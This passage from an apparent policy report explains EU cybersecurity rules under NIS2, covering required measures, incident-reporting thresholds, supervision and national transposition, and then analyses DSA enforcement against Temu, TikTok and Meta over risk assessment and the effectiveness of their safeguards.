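- (e) security in buying, developing and maintaining systems
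- (f) ways of checking whether the measures work
- (g) basic cyber hygiene and training
- (h) cryptography and, where appropriate, encryption
- (i) staff security, access control and keeping track of equipment and data
- (j) multi-factor or continuous authentication and secured communications, where appropriate

Most of the ten points name a topic without saying what a company must do about it. The directive lists backups, for example, but does not specify how often to make them. The list also goes beyond data theft, because NIS2 protects services as well as information. A hospital needs a plan for a fire in its server room as much as for an intruder. Because the list is a minimum, a company that has dealt with all ten points must still ask whether its security is appropriate to the risk.

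In most sectors, national laws and authorities supply the detail. For digital services that often operate across borders, the directive required the European Commission to supply it, which it did in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024). The regulation covers cloud computing, data centres, domain names, content delivery networks (which keep copies of websites close to their visitors), online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and trust services such as electronic signatures. It also covers companies that manage IT or security for others. The Commission based the regulation's 13-chapter annex on international standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. The regulation does not cover hospitals, airlines or power companies, although the Commission may write similar requirements for them.

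The cybersecurity agency ENISA added a third layer in June 2025. *Technical Implementation Guidance* (Moulinos and Theocharidou, 2025) gives advice on each requirement in the annex and examples of evidence that a company could show an inspector.

### Multi-factor login at three levels

The safeguard that British Airways lacked at the first step of its 2018 breach, a second login factor, appears at all three levels.

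| Level | What it contains on multi-factor login | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive, Article 21(2)(j) | Multi-factor or continuous authentication, "where appropriate" | Yes, through national law |
| Regulation, annex 11.7 | The same, "where appropriate", depending on how the company has classified the system or data | Yes, directly |
| ENISA's guidance | Enforce it on internet-facing systems such as email and remote desktops; prefer methods that resist phishing | No |

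Continuous authentication means checking a user's location, device and behaviour throughout a session, not only at login. The regulation's main addition is that the strength of the login must match the classification of the system or data it protects. Another chapter of the annex requires companies to classify all their systems and data by how much protection they need. If a company puts its customer database in the top class but protects it with only a password, an inspector can see that this contradicts the company's own records without being an expert in login technology. The obvious risk is that companies will classify their systems and data too low.

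The annex is stricter about administrator accounts, which need strong authentication, for example multi-factor login. The preamble advises companies to consider multi-factor login particularly for remote access and for access to sensitive information.

Exact numbers appear only in the guidance. Moulinos and Theocharidou recommend passwords of at least 8 characters for accounts with a second factor and 14 for accounts without one. They treat codes sent by text message or email as a last resort. They suggest using login records, configuration files and the risk assessment behind the company's choice as evidence.

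Even so, none of these binding texts unconditionally requires a second factor for a contractor who logs in from outside. An inspector would have to argue from the preamble and the guidance that it was appropriate, much as the UK regulator argued against British Airways. The inspector would have a stronger case than under the GDPR, though, because the law lists the measure and the company has to explain why it didn't use it.

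The annex similarly lists events that monitoring logs should record where appropriate, including new user accounts, wider permissions and everything that administrators do. Such logs would have helped with weaknesses that the UK regulator found at British Airways and Marriott. But the annex requires a company to respond to an alarm "in a timely manner" without setting a number of hours, so open-textured wording remains even in these more detailed rules. An authority would still have to decide whether the 58 hours that Capita took were too many.

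### Departing from the annex

Many requirements in the annex apply only "where appropriate", "where applicable" or "to the extent feasible". Under Article 2(2) of the regulation, a company that decides not to follow one of these requirements must document its reasoning "in a comprehensible manner". For example, a cloud provider with an old control system that cannot handle a second login factor could record that limitation and note that staff can reach the system only from one locked room.

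An authority can still reject a written reason, because the same article requires an appropriate level of security overall.

The preamble also allows a company that is too small to carry out a requirement to take other measures that achieve the same purpose. For example, a firm of five people may be unable to give conflicting duties to different employees, but its manager can supervise the work more closely or keep more detailed logs. Companies of any size may leave a security update uninstalled if its disadvantages outweigh its cybersecurity benefits, provided that they record and justify the decision.

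Written reasons were prudent under the GDPR, as British Airways' missing risk assessment showed. NIS2 makes them a legal duty, so failing to document a departure from the annex is a breach even if the departure was sensible.

The annex also treats cost slightly differently. When companies choose how to deal with a risk, they must consider "the cost of implementation in relation to the expected benefit". This is closer to Judge Learned Hand's comparison of cost and harm than anything in Article 32 of the GDPR is. But cost relative to benefit is only one of several factors, and managers must formally accept whatever risk remains. The annex does not specify whose benefit counts, but it probably includes harm avoided by customers and the public, because proportionality under NIS2 covers the social and economic impact of incidents.

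### When an incident is "significant"

NIS2 is much more exact about reporting. It requires organisations to report significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. An organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. It counts as aware once an initial assessment has given it reasonable certainty that a significant incident has occurred.

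For the digital services it covers, the Commission replaced the general definition with numbers. An incident is significant if it caused or could cause direct losses of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The percentage therefore matters only for companies with a turnover below €10 million. Lost revenue and compensation to customers count towards the loss, but fines and later security upgrades do not. An incident that could kill someone or seriously damage their health is always significant. So is suspected malicious access that could cause severe disruption, even if the intruder has not yet used it.

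There are also thresholds for each type of service.

| Service | Complete outage | Reduced availability |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud, content delivery and managed IT services | More than 30 minutes | More than an hour, for over 5% of EU users or 1 million |
| Data centres | Any length | More than an hour |
| Domain name service providers | More than 30 minutes | Average response time above 10 seconds for more than an hour |
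| Trust services | More than 20 minutes | Any length, for over 1% of EU users or 200,000 |
| Marketplaces, search engines and social networks | Any length, for over 5% of EU users or 1 million | Any length, for over 5% of EU users or 1 million |

Where the table gives a percentage and a number, the smaller figure applies. Planned maintenance does not count.

If the online retailer from the earlier examples, with 2 million customers in the EU, lets other traders sell on its site, it becomes an online marketplace with a reporting threshold of 100,000 users. On a literal reading, it must then report any unplanned crash of the whole site, even one that lasts a minute. A cloud provider can be completely unavailable for half an hour before it reaches its own outage threshold, although its customers may include hospitals. This difference is hard to justify, and it shows that exact thresholds can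 be badly chosen. Their advantage is that staff on duty at night can apply them without consulting a lawyer.

The thresholds also help authorities notice weak security. Two or more smaller incidents within six months count as one significant incident if they have the same apparent cause and their combined losses exceed the financial threshold. Three failed software updates costing €200,000 each would qualify. According to the regulation's preamble, such repeated incidents can indicate significant weaknesses in how a company manages risk. Under NIS2, the mere act of reporting must not increase an organisation's liability, but an authority can still investigate what the report reveals.

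### Is a detailed list better than a standard?

A list makes planning easier because a company can go through the annex, see what it lacks and estimate the cost. Skadden's *NIS2 Update* (2025) warns that many companies new to this kind of regulation will have to invest significantly to meet the requirements.

A list of measures makes proof easier for both sides. An inspector can check whether the backup test or access review exists. A company sued after a breach has to show that its measures were appropriate, as the Court of Justice held in the Bulgarian tax agency case, and a file organised around the annex would be good evidence. The list also offers some protection against hindsight, because it was written before anyone knew which route a particular intruder would take.

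The usual objection to listed measures is that companies will write documents instead of improving their security. Moulinos and Theocharidou count ten topic-specific policies that a company must document in addition to its general security policy. A company can have all of these and still be insecure, as the France Travail case showed. The annex is meant to prevent this by requiring companies to test their security, check whether their measures work and arrange independent reviews. Whether that is enough depends on whether authorities check the test results or only the date of the last test.

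The list also does not give complete certainty. Following all of ENISA's guidance does not guarantee compliance, and each member state decides how strictly to supervise. Moulinos and Theocharidou remark that an authority would be very strict if it demanded every piece of evidence they mention.

Lists also go out of date, and part of this one was arguably out of date when the Commission adopted it. The annex requires companies to change login credentials "at predefined intervals". The US standards agency NIST had advised against routine password changes since 2017, because people tend to choose a weak variation of the old password. ENISA's guidance recommends changing passwords "as necessary", for example after a security incident, but guidance cannot override a regulation. The requirement also lacks the words "where appropriate", so a company can't use the procedure for documented departures.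 Its best option is probably to set a very long interval for passwords and shorter ones for credentials such as encryption keys, where regular replacement makes more sense.

The three levels reduce this problem if each detail is placed at the right level. Changing the directive requires the Parliament and the Council to agree. The Commission can amend its regulation with the approval of a committee of member states, and ENISA can revise its guidance even more easily. Password lengths are rightly in the guidance, and the rule on changing passwords should have been there too. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models similarly puts the detail of a broad duty in a separate document.

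On balance, the list seems worth having for ordinary cybersecurity, because a list works well for requiring the basic measures that most companies in the GDPR cases lacked. It would help much less where specialists do not yet agree on what works.

### Essential and important entities

NIS2 generally applies to medium-sized and large organisations in the sectors it lists, and divides them into two classes. Large organisations in the most critical sectors, such as energy, transport, banking and health, are "essential entities". An organisation is large if it has at least 250 employees, or if its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million. Medium-sized organisations in these sectors are usually "important entities", as are medium-sized and large ones in less critical sectors such as food and postal services.

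Some organisations are essential whatever their size, including domain name service providers and central government bodies. Telecoms operators are essential from medium size upwards. Member states can also designate others, such as the only provider of a service the economy depends on.

A private hospital with 300 employees is therefore an essential entity, while one with 100 is normally an important entity. Online marketplaces, search engines and social networks belong to the less critical sectors, so even a social network with 100 million users is normally only an important entity, although the DSA puts the same company in its strictest class. This difference makes some sense because NIS2 is mainly concerned with services that society cannot do without, and most people could manage for a day without a social network.

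Both classes owe the same duty under Article 21. The class determines only how closely the authority watches an organisation.

### Inspections before and after a problem

Article 32 sets out what authorities can do to essential entities, and Article 33 does the same for important ones. These are minimum powers, which national laws can extend.

| Power | Essential entities | Important entities |
|---|---|---|
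| When the authority can start | At any time (ex ante supervision) | When it has evidence, an indication or information of a breach (ex post supervision) |
| Inspections | On site and remote, including random checks | On site and remote, after the event |
| Security audits | Regular, targeted and ad hoc | Targeted |
| Security scans and requests for documents | Yes | Yes |
| Warnings, binding instructions and orders to fix weaknesses | Yes | Yes |
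| Appointing an officer to monitor compliance | Yes | No |
| Suspending a certification or authorisation | Yes, as a last resort | No |
| Temporary ban on top managers | Yes, as a last resort | No |
| Maximum fine, at least | €10 million or 2% of turnover | €7 million or 1.4% of turnover |

The two tiers differ mostly in the first row. Once an authority has a reason to investigate an important entity, it can demand nearly the same documents and issue nearly the same orders as it can for an essential entity. "Information" about an alleged breach is reason enough, and a customer's complaint could presumably provide it.

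Routine inspections would fill a gap in GDPR enforcement by finding inadequate security before a breach. In the earlier example of 1,000 retailers, half of which had no multi-factor login, breaches drew attention to 17 or 18 of the companies without it each year. If an authority inspected 50 of the 1,000 at random, it would expect to find 25 without multi-factor login. It could also learn what adequate security looks like in practice from the 25 that had it. NIS2 does not cover retailers as such, but the same arithmetic applies to hospitals.

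NIS2 does not set a minimum number of inspections and lets authorities prioritise by risk, so an essential entity may wait years for its first inspection. Authorities can save money by requiring a targeted audit by an independent body, which the audited company normally pays for. NIS2 also contains no general duty to publish the results. An authority must give detailed reasons to the company concerned and can order it to make aspects of an infringement public, but other companies may never learn why an inspector found a company's measures adequate.

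Five kinds of conduct always count as serious infringements: repeated violations, failing to report or remedy significant incidents, failing to fix weaknesses after binding instructions, obstructing audits, and giving false or grossly inaccurate information. Weak security is not on this list by itself, but it automatically counts as serious once the authority has told the company to correct it and the company has not. The authority can more easily prove that a company ignored an instruction than that the company's original judgement about risk was unreasonable.

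### What managers must do

Article 20 requires the management bodies of both essential and important entities to approve the cybersecurity measures, oversee their introduction and take training. Member states must make it possible to hold managers liable for infringements, but can decide what form that liability takes.

The Commission's regulation makes this more concrete for digital companies. Their management must approve the security policy and review it at least once a year, and at least one person must report directly to management on security. Managers or their delegates must also accept the remaining risks. If the retailer's board signs a document accepting that stolen backups would be readable, it cannot later claim that it was not told about this risk.

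NIS2 allows board members to be held personally liable, whereas under the GDPR, as the Court of Justice read it in *Deutsche Wohnen*, an authority can fine a company without identifying anyone who was responsible. The argument for involving the board is that it controls the budget, so a security manager who is refused money for encryption should not take the blame alone. But personal liability may also lead directors to approve whichever measures produce the most reassuring paperwork.

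An authority can seek to suspend a company's managers only after milder measures, such as a warning or a binding instruction, have failed and the company has missed a further deadline set by the authority. The authority can then ask a court or another competent body to temporarily bar the chief executive or legal representative from managing that company. The ban ends when the company has done what the authority required, so its purpose is to make the company comply rather than to punish a past breach. It does not apply to public administration.

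### National laws and enforcement in late 2026

Member states had to pass their NIS2 laws by 17 October 2024. That November, the European Commission sent formal notices to 23 of the 27 for missing the deadline. Six states had transposed the directive by January 2025. Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors* (2025) listed eight that still had no law in August: Bulgaria, France, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain and Sweden.

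In July 2026, the Commission took France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain to the Court of Justice and asked for financial penalties. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* notes that states rarely pay in such cases, because they usually pass the law before the court rules. The Irish Times' *Ireland facing €2.8m penalty plus daily fines* (2026) reported in August that Ireland had still not complied. The responsible minister expected to complete the process by the end of the year.

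Ireland's delay matters for the rest of the EU because most of the digital companies covered by the Commission's regulation answer to the authority of one member state, normally the one where they take most of their cybersecurity decisions. For several American technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin, that could well be Ireland. The regulation applies there directly, but an Irish law has to provide the powers to inspect and fine that NIS2 prescribes. Until Ireland passes that law, it cannot fully enforce the regulation's detailed requirements.

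On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed targeted amendments to the directive. Cork Safety Alerts' *Ireland Referred to EU Court of Justice Over Delayed Cybersecurity Law* describes them as intended to provide greater legal clarity. The Commission also wants to make compliance easier, and officials have blamed such difficulties for some of the delays, according to The Record. Any amendment needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council, and member states may then have to revise laws they have only just passed.

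Romania provides one of the few documented fines. According to Grosereanu (2026), in *Se scriu deja primele amenzi pentru firmele care nu respectă noile obligații*, its cybersecurity authority had begun proceedings for its first penalties by early September 2026, under a law that allows fines from 1,000 lei (about €200) up to €10 million or a share of turnover. On 30 September the authority announced the first fine, 50,000 lei (about €10,000) for a public institution. According to the web agency WebFixer's *NIS2 pentru IMM-uri* (2026), the institution had failed to register with the authority in time. The case did not involve an attack or stolen data.

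This case does not show what Article 21 requires, because the authority only had to check whether the organisation had registered by the deadline, not assess its security measures. A new authority would naturally start with registration breaches, since they are easy to prove and it needs the register to know whom to supervise.

Decisions about weak security still come mainly from data protection authorities. In May 2026, the Italian authority fined the telecoms company Wind Tre €1.7 million for security failures that affected more than 365,000 customers. The European Data Protection Board's *Italian DPA fines Wind Tre EUR 1,7 million for data security failures* lists Articles 5 and 32 of the GDPR as the legal basis. Telecoms operators are also subject to NIS2, but they cannot be fined a second time for the same conduct. If data protection authorities continue to act first, NIS2 fines for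 inadequate measures may therefore be limited mostly to incidents in which no personal data leaked, such as a power cut or a hospital system failure.

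## Temu's fine for a poor risk assessment

On 28 May 2026, the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million under the DSA for assessing its risks badly. The Commission did not decide then whether Temu's safeguards were good enough. It took up that question in November and has so far made only preliminary findings. Temu belongs to the Chinese group PDD Holdings and has 130 million consumers in the EU (Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *EU fines Temu €200M over unsafe toys, non-compliant products*).

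### First assess, then mitigate

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks of their services. These risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to public health, children and people's well-being. A listing for an unsafe toy belongs to the first group, because the DSA's definition of illegal content includes information about the sale of illegal products.

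The assessment must be specific to the service and consider how severe and how likely each risk is. The platform must also examine how its own systems, including recommendations and content moderation, affect the risks, and whether people manipulate the service. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

Article 35 then requires mitigation measures tailored to the risks the platform found. Read literally, this rewards a platform for finding few risks. A marketplace that concludes it has hardly any dangerous chargers can present a few checks as proportionate. No one can properly judge those checks until the assessment is corrected.

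### Two sets of preliminary findings and one decision

| Date | What the Commission did | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | Opened formal proceedings | Illegal products, addictive design, recommendations, researchers' access to data | Partly open |
| 28 July 2025 | Issued preliminary findings | Risk assessment | Replaced by the decision of May 2026 |
| 28 May 2026 | Adopted a non-compliance decision with a €200 million fine | Risk assessment | The Commission's final decision, under appeal |
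| 26 October 2026 | Accepted Temu's action plan | Remedies for the poor assessment | Temu is carrying it out |
| 17 November 2026 | Issued new preliminary findings | Mitigation measures | Provisional |

The European consumer organisation BEUC complained about Temu in May 2024. The Commission designated Temu as a very large platform on 31 May and sent its first request for information four weeks later. When the Commission opened proceedings, *Chinese shopping platform Temu hit by EU investigation over illegal products* (Akkoc, 2024) described concerns that Temu was doing too little to stop the sale of illegal products.

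The European Commission's own summary of its July 2025 findings, *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2025), mentions only the duty to assess the risks properly. The findings are easy to misread as also covering mitigating them, as TechNode's *EU finds Temu in violation of Digital Services Act over illicit products* (2025) reported.

### What was wrong with the 2024 assessment

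The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults:

- Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about its own service, such as public reports and product tests.
- It seriously underestimated how often EU consumers are likely to come across illegal items.
- It did not properly assess how the design of its service could spread illegal products further, for example through its recommendations or the influencers it uses to promote goods.

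The first fault is the easiest to establish, because an official can see from the assessment where its figures come from. Establishing the second requires outside evidence of how common illegal products are on Temu, so an independent testing organisation bought products on the Commission's behalf, as an ordinary customer would.

A "very high percentage" of the chargers it selected failed basic safety tests. A "high percentage" of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity, because they contained chemicals above the legal limits or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. The press release doesn't give exact failure rates or the number of products tested.

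The European Commission also used data from customs and market surveillance authorities, which showed high rates of non-compliance in the same product categories. The rest of its evidence came from third parties and from Temu, including the 2024 assessment, an interim report from 2025 and replies to two requests for information.

### How much test purchases can prove

Even a small test can refute a low estimate. Suppose a marketplace estimates that 2% of its chargers are unsafe, and testers buy 50 at random. If the estimate were right, the chance of five or more failing would be only about 1 in 300.

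Testers seldom choose products at random, though. If they picked the cheapest or most suspicious chargers, the results would overstate the failure rate for chargers in general, and would be weak evidence about the clothes and garden tools on the same site. The customs data may be skewed in the same direction, since officers tend to open parcels they suspect.

This matters less for the finding against Temu than it would for an estimate of all the illegal goods on the site. The Commission had to show that Temu's assessment was poor, and Temu could have bought and tested the same kinds of product itself. Much better results would have given it a good answer. The published results cover only Temu, so they do not show that its competitors are safer. BEUC argues in *Commission’s findings on Temu is a first step* that SHEIN, AliExpress and Amazon also fail to take appropriate measures.

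Test purchases have a clear advantage over the evidence in most GDPR cases because they are less exposed to hindsight. The UK regulator examined British Airways' security after an intruder had shown where it was weak, whereas the Commission could test chargers before one started a fire. The Commission also did not treat each illegal product as a breach of the Digital Services Act. An official quoted in Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* said the case was about whether Temu had mechanisms to detect and stop illegal products, not about "100 or 200" of them. The Court of Justice took much the same approach to data breaches in the Bulgarian tax agency case.

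### Why the Commission called it particularly serious

A poor risk assessment might seem a lesser offence than failing to reduce the risks, because it does not hurt anyone directly. A platform could have excellent safeguards despite a poor assessment, or describe its risks perfectly and do nothing about them.

The Commission nevertheless called the failure a "particularly serious infringement", because risk assessments are one of the cornerstones of the DSA. The law's structure supports this view, since platforms must match their mitigation measures to the assessment and outsiders rely on it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, complained that Temu's assessment left "regulators, users, and the public in the dark" about the potential harm.

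The Commission considered the EU users affected when it set the fine, but did not include a calculation in its press release. The €200 million fine is not severe relative to the maximum. PDD Holdings had revenue of roughly €50 billion in 2024, so the maximum of 6% of the group's turnover would be about €3 billion, and the fine is around 7% of that. Under the EDPB's method for GDPR fines, which the Commission need not follow, a starting amount at that level would correspond to an infringement of *low* seriousness. The Commission may have been lenient because it had fined only one other company under the DSA. It fined that company, X, €120 million in December 2025 (Slaughter and May, *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*).

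### Temu's objections and its appeal

Temu told Tech Policy Press that it respected the DSA's objectives but disagreed with the decision (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*). It considers the fine disproportionate and, according to Politis, pointed out that the decision concerned its first assessment.

This argument is a better reason to reduce the fine than to cancel it. Temu's duties began about four months after its designation, and most other platforms did not publish their first assessments until late November 2024, so it had few examples to learn from. But a company doesn't need an example to know that an assessment of its own service should use evidence about that service.

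*Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine* (Tar and Crofts, 2026) reports that PDD Holdings and another Temu company, Whaleco Technology, have appealed. Such appeals go to the EU's General Court, which can cancel, reduce or increase a DSA fine. The judges may have to decide how much freedom a platform has to choose its assessment methods. The Court of Justice gave companies some discretion over their security measures under the GDPR, and Temu could ask for similar discretion here. That would help it defend a choice between two sensible ways of estimating a risk, but not a failure to look for evidence.

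### The action plan

An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so Temu still had to correct its risk assessment. Article 75 of the DSA subjects a platform to "enhanced supervision" once the Commission has found a breach of the special duties for very large services. The platform must propose an action plan that includes an independent audit of whether it carries the plan out.

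Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit its plan. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, then had a month to give an opinion, and the Commission had another month to decide and set a period for implementation. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu may face periodic penalty payments if it does not comply. The Commission is thus also supervising how Temu corrects its failures, whereas the fines against British Airways and Marriott punished failures that were already over.

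The Commission accepted the plan on 26 October. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) describes five measures:

1. Temu will carry out a risk analysis tailored to its own platform.
2. It will use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its safeguards reduce the risk of illegal content.
3. It will assess the limits of its content moderation.
4. It will examine whether its recommendations help illegal goods spread.
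5. It will study "intentional manipulation and amplification", including sellers who use Temu's features to promote potentially illegal listings.

Most of this restates what Article 34 already required in 2024. All five measures concern finding out about the risk, and none directly requires Temu to remove a particular toy or test more chargers.

The demand for reliable metrics is probably the most useful part, because the figures platforms like to publish can be misleading. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 illegal listings in one month and removes 4,000. The next month it has 20,000 and removes 6,000. Removals have risen by half, but the number of illegal listings still on sale has gone from 6,000 to 14,000. A better metric would be the share of randomly purchased products that fail a safety test, measured before and after each new safeguard. This costs more, since somebody has to buy the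 products and pay a laboratory to test them.

Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment, due in late February 2027. It will cover the six months to 30 November 2026, starting almost exactly when the period covered by the fine ended. EconoTimes' *EU Gives Temu Four Months to Carry Out Digital Services Act Plan* (2026) describes the same four months as the period for implementing the plan.

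### The three weaknesses alleged in November

Three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission turned to Article 35. In *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, the Commission alleges that Temu lacks "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against illegal products, and criticises its product checks, content moderation and sanctions on sellers. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) gives the details.

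The Commission alleges that Temu seldom requires sellers to submit test reports, and that many of the reports it does receive go unchecked. Temu has classed toys, electronics and cosmetics as high risk, but does not prioritise them in physical checks. It has often not followed up the results of spot checks, and has not increased inspections as the number of listings has grown.

Cost would be a poor excuse for failing to set priorities. Suppose a marketplace can afford 10,000 physical checks a year. High-risk categories make up 5% of its listings, and 30% of the products in them are unsafe, compared with 1% of everything else. The marketplace would find about 245 unsafe products by checking listings at random and about 3,000 by checking only the high-risk categories. A sensible marketplace would keep a few random checks to learn about new risks, but it could still find many times more unsafe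 products for the same money.

Temu's content moderation allegedly focuses more on the information attached to a listing and on compliance with Temu's own terms than on whether the product is safe. A charger with a complete description and good photographs can still give its owner an electric shock. Temu also compares new listings with ones it has already found non-compliant, but according to the Commission this system focuses too little on unsafe products. The number of human moderators has not kept up with the number of listings.

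Temu sanctions individual stores rather than the sellers who run them, so a seller who loses one store can carry on trading through the others. A seller can also commit many serious infringements, such as selling products that fail safety checks, before Temu suspends any of their stores.

These are allegations, and Temu may have answers to some of them. It can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the Board. Temu might argue that automated systems now do work that moderators used to do, so the number of moderators is a poor measure of its effort. That would be fair if Temu could show that these systems catch unsafe products. The Commission has not specified how many test reports or inspections would be enough.

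BEUC calls the November findings a "direct result" of its 2024 complaint. This slightly overstates the complaint's role, because only one of the three grounds BEUC lists, poor traceability of traders, is close to what the Commission now alleges. The other two are manipulative design and opaque recommendations. Temu's promises of 26 November to stop fake discounts and pressure selling, set out in the European Commission's *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026), are part of a separate case under consumer law.

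### Why the assessment came first

The Commission fined Temu for a poor risk assessment before it made any formal findings about the company's safeguards. It has not explained this order, and the evidence on the assessment may simply have been ready first, but there are good reasons for it. The Commission only had to compare the assessment with the facts and the wording of Article 34 to show that it was poor. Before it can show that the safeguards are inadequate, it has to decide how much checking a marketplace with a vast number of listings owes its customers, and that decision is much harder to defend in court.

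A company's own analysis also makes the second case easier. Temu cannot plausibly deny that toys and electronics are risky if it has put them in its high-risk class, so the Commission can ask why it didn't check them first. The UK regulator used British Airways' login policy in much the same way. Companies may respond by admitting less, though a fine for underestimating risks makes that less attractive.

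The main disadvantage is delay. The fine came 19 months after the proceedings opened. After more than two years of proceedings, the Commission has still not made a final decision on whether Temu's safeguards are adequate, and people have been buying the chargers all along. The Commission did at least criticise the measures without waiting for the new assessment, which would have delayed its criticism until 2027.

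If the Commission confirms the November findings, it can fine Temu again, and Temu will have to submit another action plan, this time for its safeguards. Temu would probably object that the first fine already took account of the users exposed to illegal products. That objection is unlikely to rule out a second fine, because Articles 34 and 35 impose separate duties, but it could be a reason for a smaller one.

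## How the Commission judged mitigation at TikTok and Meta

TikTok and Meta already had many safeguards when the Commission criticised them in 2026, so the Commission had to decide what makes a measure "effective" under Article 35 of the DSA. It has mostly looked at whether the measures change what happens to users, and has given little credit for the number of tools a company offers. Its findings against TikTok and Meta are preliminary, but it has reached a final decision on the same duty in its case against the Chinese marketplace AliExpress.

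### Screen-time tools that users can dismiss

On 6 February 2026, almost two years after opening proceedings, the European Commission preliminarily found TikTok's design addictive. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services* (2026) names four features: infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The Commission argues that the constant reward of new videos puts users into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use.

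TikTok offers screen-time tools and parental controls to counter this. The Commission questions whether people will use them, because it thinks the screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss and the parental controls take too much time and skill to set up.

Suppose teenagers spend an average of 120 minutes a day on an app. After an hour the app prompts them to stop, and one in ten does, saving an hour each. Parental controls would also save an hour, but only one family in ten turns them on. Even if the two groups don't overlap, average use falls by just 12 minutes, or 10%. Changing the default design so that everybody watched 15% less would reduce average use more than both tools together. The average may also overstate how much the tools help teenagers who use the app compulsively, because they are probably the most likely to dismiss the prompt.

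The Commission also alleges that TikTok disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. This weakens TikTok's defence of its tools, because the company can hardly show that they have reduced night-time use if it ignores how much there is.

The Commission wants TikTok to change the "basic design" of its service. For example, TikTok could disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommendations. These changes would also affect adults who use the app without trouble, so TikTok can question whether they are proportionate. The Commission has not published an estimate of how much the changes would reduce compulsive use.

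A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

### Safeguards that wear off

The Commission had not announced a final decision on addictive design by early December, but it had issued two more sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, one in July on minors' accounts and one on 6 November on the "For You" feed. The November findings concern "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches a few videos about sadness or dieting is shown more and more of them.

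Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that the Commission found TikTok's techniques for varying the feed ineffective. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. A safeguard that passes a one-day test may therefore still fail over a month of use.

The investigators analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, because the alleged harm comes from repetition. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations more on what users explicitly ask for and less on signals such as how long they watch. Changing the recommendations interferes less with freedom of expression than deleting the videos would, because people could still find them.

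*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) quotes TikTok's reply that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. This reply does not address the allegation that the controls stop working.

Experiments could settle part of the dispute. Martin describes an internal TikTok review of changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The company withheld these changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. Comparing the two groups would be a good way to test the changes, but withholding them leaves millions of people without protection. The control group included a 16-year-old boy who had been watching a series of videos about sadness and suicide before he died by suicide in early 2022. The Commission could reasonably ask for the results of such experiments, and ask how soon a company extends a safeguard to everyone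 once it appears to work.

### Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram

The harm from scam advertisements is less disputed than the harm from infinite scroll, and Meta earns money from the advertisements it shows. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, millions of deceptive advertisements have appeared billions of times in the EU.

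The Commission alleges that Meta did not properly assess how likely and severe this risk was. It also says Meta paid too little attention to tactics scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated images of public figures who seem to have profited from an investment.

Meta also allegedly failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam advertisements, often automatically, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting them. The most damaging allegation is that Meta failed to learn from experience, since the risk it had identified remained largely unchanged over its first four annual risk assessments. A weak measure is harder to defend in the fourth year than as a first attempt.

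Meta "firmly" rejects the findings. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta removed 159 million advertisements and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year. These figures show considerable effort, but not how many people saw the advertisements before Meta removed them. The Commission's round numbers suggest that each advertisement appeared very roughly a thousand times. Removing an advertisement after ten views protects far more people than removing it after a thousand, but a platform can report one removal in either case.

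The consumer organisation BEUC has tested how Meta responds to reports. In *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026), BEUC's director general states that Meta "rejected nearly 43%" of advertisements flagged as illegal, presumably meaning that it declined to remove them. This supports the allegation about reporting tools, but the figure is not an error rate, because the groups that flagged the advertisements may have made some mistakes.

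The Commission suggests that Meta verify advertisers, exchange warnings with banks, train its human reviewers better and make it easier to report many suspected scams at once. Meta replies that it already verifies advertisers, among other measures, so the dispute will probably be about how many advertisers Meta verifies and whether a scammer can pass verification with a fake identity. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion.

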